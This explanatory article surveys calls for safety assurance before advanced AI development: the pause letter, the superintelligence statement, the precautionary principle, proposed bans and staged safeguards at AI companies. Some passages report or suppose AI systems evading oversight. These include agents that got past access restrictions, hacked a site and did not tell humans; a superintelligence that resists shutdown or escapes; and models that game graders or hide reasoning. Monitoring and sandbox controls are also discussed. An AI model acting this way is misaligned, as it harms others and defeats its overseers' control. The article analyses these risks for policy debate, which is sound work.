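# Safety assurance before advanced AI development: what showing that the effects will be favourable would require

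## What the demand for assurance before development says

Safety assurance before development is the demand that companies build more powerful artificial intelligence only once there is good reason to expect that its effects will be favourable and that people will stay in control of it. Assurance, a term from safety engineering, means justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably, based on evidence that people other than its makers can check. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and some AI companies have made versions of this demand that differ considerably in what a developer would have to show, and when.

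The best-known early version of this demand is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released that month. More than 31,000 people signed. The letter also contains a general rule with no time limit, that developers should build powerful AI systems only when there is confidence that "their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". A system must meet both conditions, so one with manageable risks would still fail if it left society worse off, as would a beneficial one with unmanageable risks. The confidence must also be "well justified" and must grow with the size of a system's potential effects, so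 a system that could upend an economy would need a much stronger case than a program that sorts holiday photographs.

The laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would ensure any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof in criminal courts, where juries can convict while some doubt remains, and the word "certainty" does not appear in the letter. The institute supported the phrase with a footnote to the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, but those principles set a different requirement, that AI systems should "not pose unreasonable safety risk". That requirement limits how much danger may remain, whereas "beyond a reasonable doubt" describes how sure somebody must be. An engineer could establish beyond a reasonable doubt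 that a chemical plant has a one-in-a-hundred chance of exploding each year, and nobody would call the plant safe. The letter gives no figure for the danger that may remain.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Biologists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources) because of possible hazards, and at Asilomar they agreed which experiments to prohibit and what rules the others would have to follow.

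Two and a half years later the institute issued a new call, which had no deadline and covered only superintelligence. It launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories ranged from Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, to the political strategist Steve Bannon. In a single sentence, they call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only when there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed both texts, said that this was not a ban in the usual sense but "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". His comment appears in the launch announcement, which the institute's website now carries as Hardin's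 *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026).

### Five questions

Anyone who demands assurance before development has to settle five things, and somebody else will later settle whatever the text leaves open. They have to say which systems the demand covers and whether assurance must come before training a model, using it inside the company, or releasing it. They also have to say which claim about the system someone must establish, to what standard of proof, and who judges whether that has been done.

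| Question | 2023 letter | 2025 Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | For the pause, those more powerful than GPT-4; for the general rule, "powerful AI systems" | Superintelligence |
| Which act? | For the pause, training; for the general rule, development | Development |
| Which claim? | Positive effects and manageable risks; for systems that follow the protocols, safety | Development will be safe and controllable |
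| What standard of proof? | Justified confidence that grows with potential effects; for the protocols, beyond a reasonable doubt | Broad scientific consensus, with strong public buy-in as a separate condition |
| Who judges? | Independent outside experts audit the protocols; for the general rule, an unspecified "we" | Scientists and the public, with no body to declare the result |

Demands that sound alike can differ on these questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that nobody should train AI systems without a strong case that they would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. His demand specifies the act (training), the claim (control) and, loosely, the standard (a strong case), but not who would judge whether the standard had been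 met.

A month later, around 400 scientists called instead for developers to keep frontier models cut off from outside networks at first and under independent oversight, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They also wanted an international body to set containment standards for models with advanced hacking abilities. Development could continue under that proposal because its conditions apply to how models are contained. In November, the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her remarks quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* included no condition for lifting either measure, so they did not specify what would have to be shown or what standard would have to be met.

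### Which systems, and which act

The letter's first answer, "more powerful than GPT-4", depends on how developers make a model. A model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers run it over large amounts of text and other data, adjusting the numbers to make it better at predicting what comes next. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, human raters or an automatic check score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training includes this and other refinements made after pretraining. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far, so the frontier moves as models improve, while GPT-4 is a fixed reference point.

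In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute proposed measuring a system's power by the total computation used to train it, which it said most researchers then considered a good proxy. The proxy has since become less reliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have achieved significant gains with techniques that let a system use more computing power on intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Improvement also comes increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's summary of the report, *AI Safety Report 2026*. Regulators could count post-training towards a limit on training computation, but the limit would not cover gains that come from letting a model work longer on each answer.

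"Superintelligence" is no more firmly defined. In the launch announcement, Hardin defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The context paragraph that accompanies the Statement, reproduced in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's (thezvi) *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that beat every living person at two thirds of such tasks and lagged at the rest would be prohibited under the first definition but not the second. Press reports made the meaning less clear still. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) presented the Statement as being about artificial general intelligence, a lower and more contested threshold.

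The Future of Life Institute stressed in 2023 that it did not want to stop AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market. By September of that year, its policy list had moved the check from development to deployment. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) proposes licences for deploying powerful systems, which developers would get only by proving those systems "safe, secure, and ethical". A check before release can address the risk that customers will misuse a model. It comes late for the risk that a model will escape its developer's control, because by then the model exists and may have been in use inside the company for months. Neither the letter nor the Statement mentions internal deployment, which is a developer's use of an unreleased model for real work, such as helping to build the next model.

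The policy analyst Dean Ball raised a further difficulty with the word "development" in the Statement, in an exchange that thezvi reproduces. Ball did not see how existing research could proceed in practice under a prohibition that lasts "until proven safe". The prohibition blocks the evidence that would lift it if scientists can learn how a superintelligent system behaves only by building something close to one, but not if they can learn enough from weaker systems or from theory. Ball added that he would have kept quiet about a flat "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had imagined that the drafters meant the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

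### Favourable, safe, controllable

Advocates of assurance often conflate the claims that a system is favourable, safe and controllable. A system is favourable if its effects on people are good on balance, safe if it will not cause serious harm, and controllable if people keep a lasting ability to direct, correct, restrict and shut it down.

A controllable system can still have bad social effects. A program that flawlessly writes propaganda on request, and stops as soon as its owner tells it to, is completely under the owner's control but leaves the public worse off. So does a perfectly obedient system that gives one company or government a decisive advantage over everyone else.

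A harmless system does not have to be controllable either. A small program that copies itself between computers and only displays a greeting may be impossible to recall, yet it hurts nobody. *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI policy statement of late November 2026, raises the possibility that even a perfectly aligned AI, if it were vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control". An AI is aligned to the degree that it pursues what its developers and users intend. A fully aligned system might do only good for decades while nobody retained the means to overrule it. Whether that would be acceptable depends on what people want to keep for themselves, so no test of the system could settle it.

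A system can also be safe as a product and still have unfavourable effects. An AI that injures nobody and makes no dangerous errors could take over so much paid work that most people lose their income and bargaining power. The Future of Life Institute raised this sort of concern when it asked in the letter whether we should "automate away all the jobs".

These claims need different evidence. Engineers can test at least some aspects of control on the system itself. Whether its effects will be favourable depends on who uses it, for what, and how laws and labour markets respond, and a laboratory can reproduce very little of that. The letter's condition of positive effects is therefore probably the hardest to meet before development. The Statement omits this condition, but its requirement of public buy-in may partly serve the same purpose, since it lets the people who would live with the effects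 decide whether they are worth having.

### Burden of proof, standard of proof, and precaution

The burden of proof determines who must make the case, and the standard of proof determines how strong it must be. Lawmakers can set the two separately. They could put the burden on developers but require only that safety be more likely than not, or leave it with critics but accept any plausible sign of danger as enough. Where no special law applies, a company may train what it likes until someone shows a reason to stop it. Both the letter and the Statement would reverse this, so that development waits until whoever wants to go ahead has made the case. The institute's proposal for licences explicitly puts the burden on the developer.

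Much of the dispute over the standard comes from critics who interpret it as a demand for certainty. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, does not think anyone could ever "prove" a superintelligence safe. Writing as thezvi, he reads the demand as one for a very low risk, "Not zero, but far lower than it is now", which is how people treat most other dangerous things. The Statement doesn't use the words "prove" or "certain". Its phrase "broad scientific consensus" refers to agreement among experts and doesn't specify what probability of disaster those experts could accept.

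Environmental lawyers and philosophers have debated a similar shift for decades under the name of the precautionary principle. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, scientific uncertainty does not justify inaction in the face of a serious threat. The usual example is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone "cost-effective measures". In the strong form, any scientifically plausible and serious hazard requires precaution. The standard example is the 1998 Wingspread Statement, which omits the reference to cost. Commentators commonly take it to move the burden of proof to industry. Some teaching material, such as Penn State's *The Precautionary and Risk Based Principles*, also attributes that move to the Rio wording, which does not specify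 who bears the burden of proof.

Critics call the weak form trivial because no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking precautions. They call the strong form incoherent because precautions can also do serious harm, so the principle forbids them too. The essay *Precautions & nature* describes the strong form as "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". This second objection applies to AI with little change. A long delay might lead to deaths that AI-assisted medicine would have prevented, so a strong precautionary rule would seem to require assurance about the delay as well.

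Steel thinks the objection can be answered by proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the risk it addresses, although he finds the usual formulations too vague for this. The letter already applies a form of proportionality by requiring confidence to increase with the size of the potential effects. It also fits another reading that Steel lists, in which the principle is a rule about evidence and a new technology must meet a high standard of evidence before anyone accepts it as safe. But neither point removes the objection, because supporters of the demand must still explain why they worry more about what AI might do than about what might be lost without it. They usually point to the size and permanence of the possible loss from AI.

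### The pause, and the positions since

The six-month pause never happened. When the period ended in September 2023, Axios reported in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, restated the demand with a condition instead of a time limit. According to The Decoder, he told The Guardian that more powerful models should stay on hold until they can meet agreed safety standards.

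The current debate over that condition has three camps. Advocates of prohibition, among them the signatories of the 2025 Statement, would ban building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public accepts it. Advocates of stepwise safeguards, including OpenAI, would let development continue but require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance. Advocates of learning through use believe that developers learn to make AI safe mainly by building, releasing and correcting it, and that requiring proof beforehand would delay the work that produces the evidence.

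## The case for no superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

Supporters of prohibiting superintelligence argue that if people lost control of one, they might never regain it, so they could not learn to keep control by trial and error. Supporters also argue that developers do not understand the systems that present methods produce, so nobody can count on getting the first attempt right. They conclude that whoever wants to build a superintelligence must first show that it will be safe, and that governments should forbid building one until then.

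The best-known version of the argument is in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit. Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs the campaign group ControlAI, has since turned the argument into draft laws. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence contains only the conclusion, so people can sign it for different reasons. Soares signed although he would have written a different text, as thezvi notes.

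### Why a loss of control might be final

People keep control of most machines because they can notice a fault and switch the machine off. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have a reason to prevent this whatever its goal, even if it didn't hate people or fear death, because it could not pursue the goal once switched off. A weak system could do little to prevent it. But a system that outperformed people at hacking, persuasion and planning could copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't control, or behave well until nobody could stop it. People would then be unable to correct any fault in it.

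In Persuasion in June 2026, Miotti called superintelligence "the ultimate principal-agent problem", because it could overpower a state's own security forces. A principal-agent problem, in economics, arises when someone acts for another person but has aims of their own. An estate agent, for example, may prefer a quick sale to a high price, though the client can at least dismiss the agent. Miotti contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which remain tools that people decide whether to use.

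At an event in Westminster in September 2026, Stuart Russell distinguished between disasters that people could recover from and those they could not. He saw a serious chance of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster, such as coordinated sabotage of power grids or financial systems that killed millions of people. According to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, he called this the best case if development continued without regulation. In his worse case, humanity permanently loses control and any say in whether it survives.

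No AI system has yet caused a lasting loss of control. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, US senator Bernie Sanders (2026) opens his case for a ban with the July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got past the company's restrictions on internet access and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. He stresses that none of the agents told a human what was happening. The incident is good evidence that a leading developer can lose track of what its systems are doing. But investigators later read the agents' messages, and OpenAI could still act on what they found. The claim that a loss of control could be permanent therefore rests on reasoning about more capable systems.

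### Why trial and error would not be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers can learn a good deal from weaker systems, but they distinguish the period before an AI could win a conflict with humanity from the period after. Every test that people could survive failing comes in the first period, and the system has to work in the second. Being able to escape changes an AI's situation, so its good behaviour beforehand may be poor evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

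The book compares this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they cannot bring the probe back for repairs after launch. The comparison understates the risk of AI in one respect, because a space agency that loses a probe can build another. But a first attempt can succeed, and space agencies have landed probes on other planets. Their engineers had a detailed theory of gravity, radiation and heat, and Yudkowsky and Soares say AI developers have nothing comparable.

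According to the summary of *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), governments should act instead of waiting for "another warning shot". A warning shot is a failure serious enough to alarm people but small enough for them to survive. How much people could learn from such failures depends largely on how fast AI capability grows. If each system is only slightly more dangerous than the one before it, lessons from the last failure will probably still apply to the next system. But if AI systems take over the work of building more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, capability could grow a great deal between one test and the next, and the lessons might be out of date by the time anyone used them. Advocates of prohibition therefore worry especially about recursive self-improvement.

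### Systems that their developers do not understand

Training sets the numbers inside an AI model automatically, so developers usually cannot point to the line of code that makes it do something, as programmers usually can with ordinary software. Miotti writes that engineers "essentially grow" these systems. He cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models. The figure can only be a rough impression, since researchers have no agreed way to measure such a share.

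Yudkowsky and Soares explain why this ignorance would matter even if a model behaved well. Training rewards behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweet things because sweet food contained energy, and people later invented sweeteners that contain almost none. An observer watching early humans eat fruit could not have told whether they wanted the energy or the taste. Similarly, a model that helps people throughout its training may have acquired some other aim that coincides with helping them only under training conditions.

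This step of the argument could fail if the science improved, but Miotti thinks capabilities are growing much faster than research into understanding and controlling them. Another objection is that people often trust things they do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They could do so because they saw its effects in patients, and because a bad reaction harmed one patient and left them free to change the treatment. If a superintelligence allowed no such trials, it would be much harder to justify relying on it without understanding how it worked.

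### How the burden moves to the developer

A government that wrongly holds back a safe superintelligence can allow it later, but it may not be able to undo a decision to allow a dangerous one. Advocates of prohibition therefore argue that the builder should bear the burden of proof. The losses from delay make this difference smaller than it looks, but advocates consider extinction a far larger loss.

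Thezvi's version of the rule would forbid any action with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence until somebody makes a strong case for it. He argues that the Statement's loudest critics should have little to lose from this, because they were most confident that superintelligence would not arrive within the next few years. If they are right, a reasonable ban would hardly affect AI development in that time. His argument assumes that regulators can tell ordinary AI development from a step that might produce superintelligence. Legislators who tried to write that distinction down found it difficult.

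### What would lift a ban

Proponents of this argument are much more definite about imposing a ban than about ending one. The Future of Life Institute at least names two conditions for lifting it, scientific consensus and public buy-in. Public buy-in is easier to measure. Thezvi cites the institute's own polling, in which 64 per cent agreed with the Statement's position and 5 per cent supported the status quo. No comparable measure exists for scientific consensus, and the Statement does not specify whether that means consensus among people who build AI, academics who study its risks, or scientists in general.

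Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction to superintelligence built with present methods and present understanding. This implies that one built by another method and understood far better might not kill anyone. They do not say what a builder would have to understand, or how others could check a builder's claim to understand it.

Miotti names no condition for ending the prohibition. He justifies it by saying that there is "no technical solution in sight" for keeping control, which suggests that a solution would change his mind. But he adds that if a brilliant scientist found one, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it. So a solution would not be enough for him unless somebody could also make every developer use it. In a later article, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues that merely slowing down would not reduce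 the threat, and again leaves open whether the ban should ever end.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced this bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It combines a temporary pause with a lasting prohibition, which differ in scope and in how they end.

The pause would apply to advanced AI development in general. It would last until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules and a procedure for reviewing models. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). So the pause would end when the government was ready to judge AI systems, even if nobody had learned more about controlling them.

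The prohibition would cover superintelligence and any system with a listed trait that could lead to it. The ban on superintelligence itself has no built-in end, and *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes it as permanent. Congress could repeal it, like any statute, but the sponsors name no evidence that should persuade it to. In this respect they go further than the Future of Life Institute.

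Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, have described superintelligence in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the system to exceed human abilities "across most domains". Both also include any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

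The choice between "match" and "exceed" matters because an AI that only matches people is what many researchers call artificial general intelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. If Astra does qualify, the summary's wording would cover a product already on sale.

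The summary and the press release both define the forbidden system by what it can do, rather than by a threshold of training computation. This avoids treating computation as a stand-in for danger. The drawback is that developers choose how much computation to use before training, but often discover what a model can do only afterwards. A developer might therefore test a model it had just made and learn that making it had broken the law.

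To catch dangerous systems earlier, the bill lists "precursor" characteristics, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, counts six of them. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one, including for use inside a company. On a press call, Casar described recursive self-improvement as a target of the bill, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill uses that term only once and doesn't define it, but the first characteristic on its list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

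A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, would enforce all this. It would monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explains as legal action that would dissolve the company, cancel its charter and close it permanently.

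Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. But its prospects in the Republican-controlled Congress were poor from the start. The day before it was introduced, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the next Congress. He thought it might attract some Republicans.

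### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it and also advised on the American bill. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence without comparing it to human intelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the definition covers an AI system that can seriously damage British security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities.

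This is closer to what advocates of prohibition fear, since a brilliant system that left governments in charge would be legal. It is also harder to apply in advance. Examiners can compare a model with people on a set of tasks, but they can't safely test whether it could overthrow the authorities. The bill therefore also relies on "precursors", which Mondaq describes as resources or inputs that developers could use to build a superintelligence. The government would monitor and restrict these. The American bill uses the word for traits of a system, and would ban systems that have them outright. According to Mondaq, the British bill includes no general pause on advanced AI.

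More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government replied that the bill was not the right approach, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Private members' bills like this one rarely become law without government support. Its second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further.

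### Would the ban catch systems already in use?

Del Schlangen argued in Reason in November 2026 that the American bill would outlaw the models that leading companies run today, and he drew much of his evidence from its sponsors. They assert in their press release that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get past restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. He allows that people could argue over whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

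The penalties make the vagueness more serious because, as Schlangen points out, they cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer who knew that a model might have one of the six traits and went ahead anyway could face prison without meaning to build a superintelligence.

Casar could answer that the bill is meant to cover these systems. In the press release he promised that it would "immediately halt" AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans, and the proposed department could supervise the removal of a dangerous ability from an otherwise acceptable model. Removing knowledge of biological weapons may be feasible. Removing the ability to do AI research would be much harder, because that research consists largely of the programming and reasoning that customers pay for. If Casar gave this answer, he also could not claim that a ban would leave ordinary AI development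 alone, as Miotti does for a separate draft that ControlAI has shown to members of Congress.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute offers a different defence in the exchange that thezvi reproduces. He says people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Dean Ball, the policy analyst who criticised the Statement, replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's point is a fair defence of a one-sentence statement whose signatories want to settle the aim before the details. It does little to justify a bill that could send people to prison, because people need to know in advance what such a bill forbids.

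Schlangen also objects that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. The advocates have the stronger argument here. If the harm is permanent, a law that applies only afterwards is useless, and states already forbid private citizens to own nerve gas whether or not they have used it. His narrower objection succeeds against this bill, but better drafting could meet much of it. Some of the problem would remain under any draft, because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. A cautious legislature therefore has to set the limit well below its best guess, which will ban some useful and harmless systems.

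### A condition that nobody could meet

One reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's two conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to stop AI more or less forever. The suspicion has some basis. Experts and passengers trust airliners because airlines have flown them for decades and engineers have learned from the crashes. Advocates of prohibition demand consensus before superintelligence is developed, which rules out the experience that usually produces consensus.

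Some of them believe that developers can instead prove a system safe before building it. A participant in the exchange whom thezvi calls Simeon maintains this, though thezvi doubts it. There is at least one encouraging precedent. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have allowed no second attempt, and concluded from calculations that it would not. They could do this because they had a good theory of nuclear reactions. AI researchers would need a similarly good theory of the systems they train, and some argue on mathematical grounds that no theory could ever guarantee control over a more capable system.

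An advocate can also accept that this requirement could amount to a permanent ban. If nobody can ever show that a superintelligence would be safe, then on this argument nobody should ever build one. Sanders and Casar already openly propose a permanent ban.

For everyone else, the condition is useful only if it is definite enough for someone to meet. A definite condition would give companies a reason to pay for safety research, because success would earn them permission to build. The Statement's condition is too vague for that. A government that disliked AI could keep the ban indefinitely by pointing to the scientists who still disagreed, and one eager to build could lift it next year by choosing which scientists to ask.

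## The case for showing safeguards at each step up in capability

Advocates of stepwise safeguards agree that developers should bear the burden of proof, but would let developers meet it in stages, with separate conditions at each capability threshold. The most prominent advocates run companies that would have to meet these conditions. Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's version in two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and a sequel on 30 November. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's version, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after the sequel, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

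### Why ask for evidence in stages

The main argument is that building one system provides some of the evidence about the next. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that Amodei told a reporter in 2024 that the dangers of AI were "an empirical question", and that he thought answering it required building and studying powerful systems. OpenAI has since learned things about its models that it probably could not have worked out beforehand. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes (closed computing environments) alone to contain its most capable models, and extended its monitoring.

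That lesson came partly from harm to Hugging Face. The security researcher Sean Heelan, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, argues that a company should train such models only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. Staged conditions are meant to supply evidence before that kind of damage happens, but some lessons may still come only after serious harm.

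Staged conditions offer a way around a problem Dean Ball raised with the Statement on Superintelligence, which is that a prohibition may block the research needed to lift it. Developers would study each system they were allowed to build and use what they learned to argue for or against building the next one.

A second argument, from Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. He accepts that developers can't reduce the risk to zero, but believes the right choices could make it "very small". If he is right, a single verdict on superintelligence would be little use, because the same technology could be acceptable from one developer and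 reckless from another.

There is also a case for starting with imperfect conditions. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, pointed out that research could take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI risks. He favoured if-then commitments, in which a company promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, the company will have specific safeguards in place before continuing. The company tries out the commitment and revises it as it finds flaws, much as software firms release an early version of a product and then improve it.

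All this assumes that people can survive a failure at any step and correct it before the next. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that people could do so at the step where an AI becomes able to defeat humanity. Altman and Brockman partly accept the worry. Their first principle is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. OpenAI had also written in September that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI's condition for that one step is close to the one that advocates of prohibition apply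 to superintelligence as a whole.

Amodei goes less far towards them. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop it first, because the benefits are large, and because he believes developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. The objection is serious because a developer who is confident of eventual success may treat every failed test as a problem to fix along the way.

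### From training to release at OpenAI

OpenAI has the most detailed published procedure of this kind. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement abilities. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical threshold if it could open up new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

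The company described what should happen between those thresholds in two texts. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, and on 18 November it explained how it reviews models from training through to release. Together they give roughly the following order.

Before a frontier training run, OpenAI staff document why they expect it to be safe. OpenAI would like this document to be a safety case, a structured argument of the kind engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. It calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that its arguments can't yet be as rigorous as those in these industries, The Indian Express reports. Staff are supposed to check the training tasks for ways a model could earn a high score by cheating. They should also measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set in advance the rate that would block further progress.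 They should not show the model's written reasoning to the automated graders that score its work, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to leave out anything that looks harmful.

Employees can then record dissent in what OpenAI calls pre-mortems, where people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. Senior leaders have to approve the run. The approvers thezvi lists are the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and he regards each approval as a veto point. He would add the board and some of the technical staff, so that the decision did not rest with one level of management.

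Once the run has started, a monitoring system checks for dangerous actions. A serious alert goes to an employee on call, and the system can pause the affected run automatically. OpenAI had already introduced a similar rule for its staff in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary was false. The rule therefore called for a pause even when a breach had not been confirmed.

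A model that finishes training must pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before customers can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the safeguards change between these stages. During training, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it depends mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes with no live internet access. A model in everyday use needs wider access, so safety depends more on whether the model behaves well on its own. An unchanged model could therefore be acceptable inside a sandbox but fail the next review.

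The procedure has gaps. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, although pretraining produces much of a model's ability. OpenAI describes them as its current thinking and expects to revise them. Several people can stop a model, but most of them work for OpenAI, which wants to sell it. The procedure is also vague about who makes the final decision. Under the November text, staff "may" take their decisions to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior employees, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can reject the panel's recommendations.

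### Amodei's five principles

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The sequel outlines a law for companies at the frontier, leaving smaller ones alone. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles:

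1. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it and when they began using it internally, as well as before release. They would have to report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
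3. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, on the model of banking supervision.
4. A company would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
5. Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gives no values.

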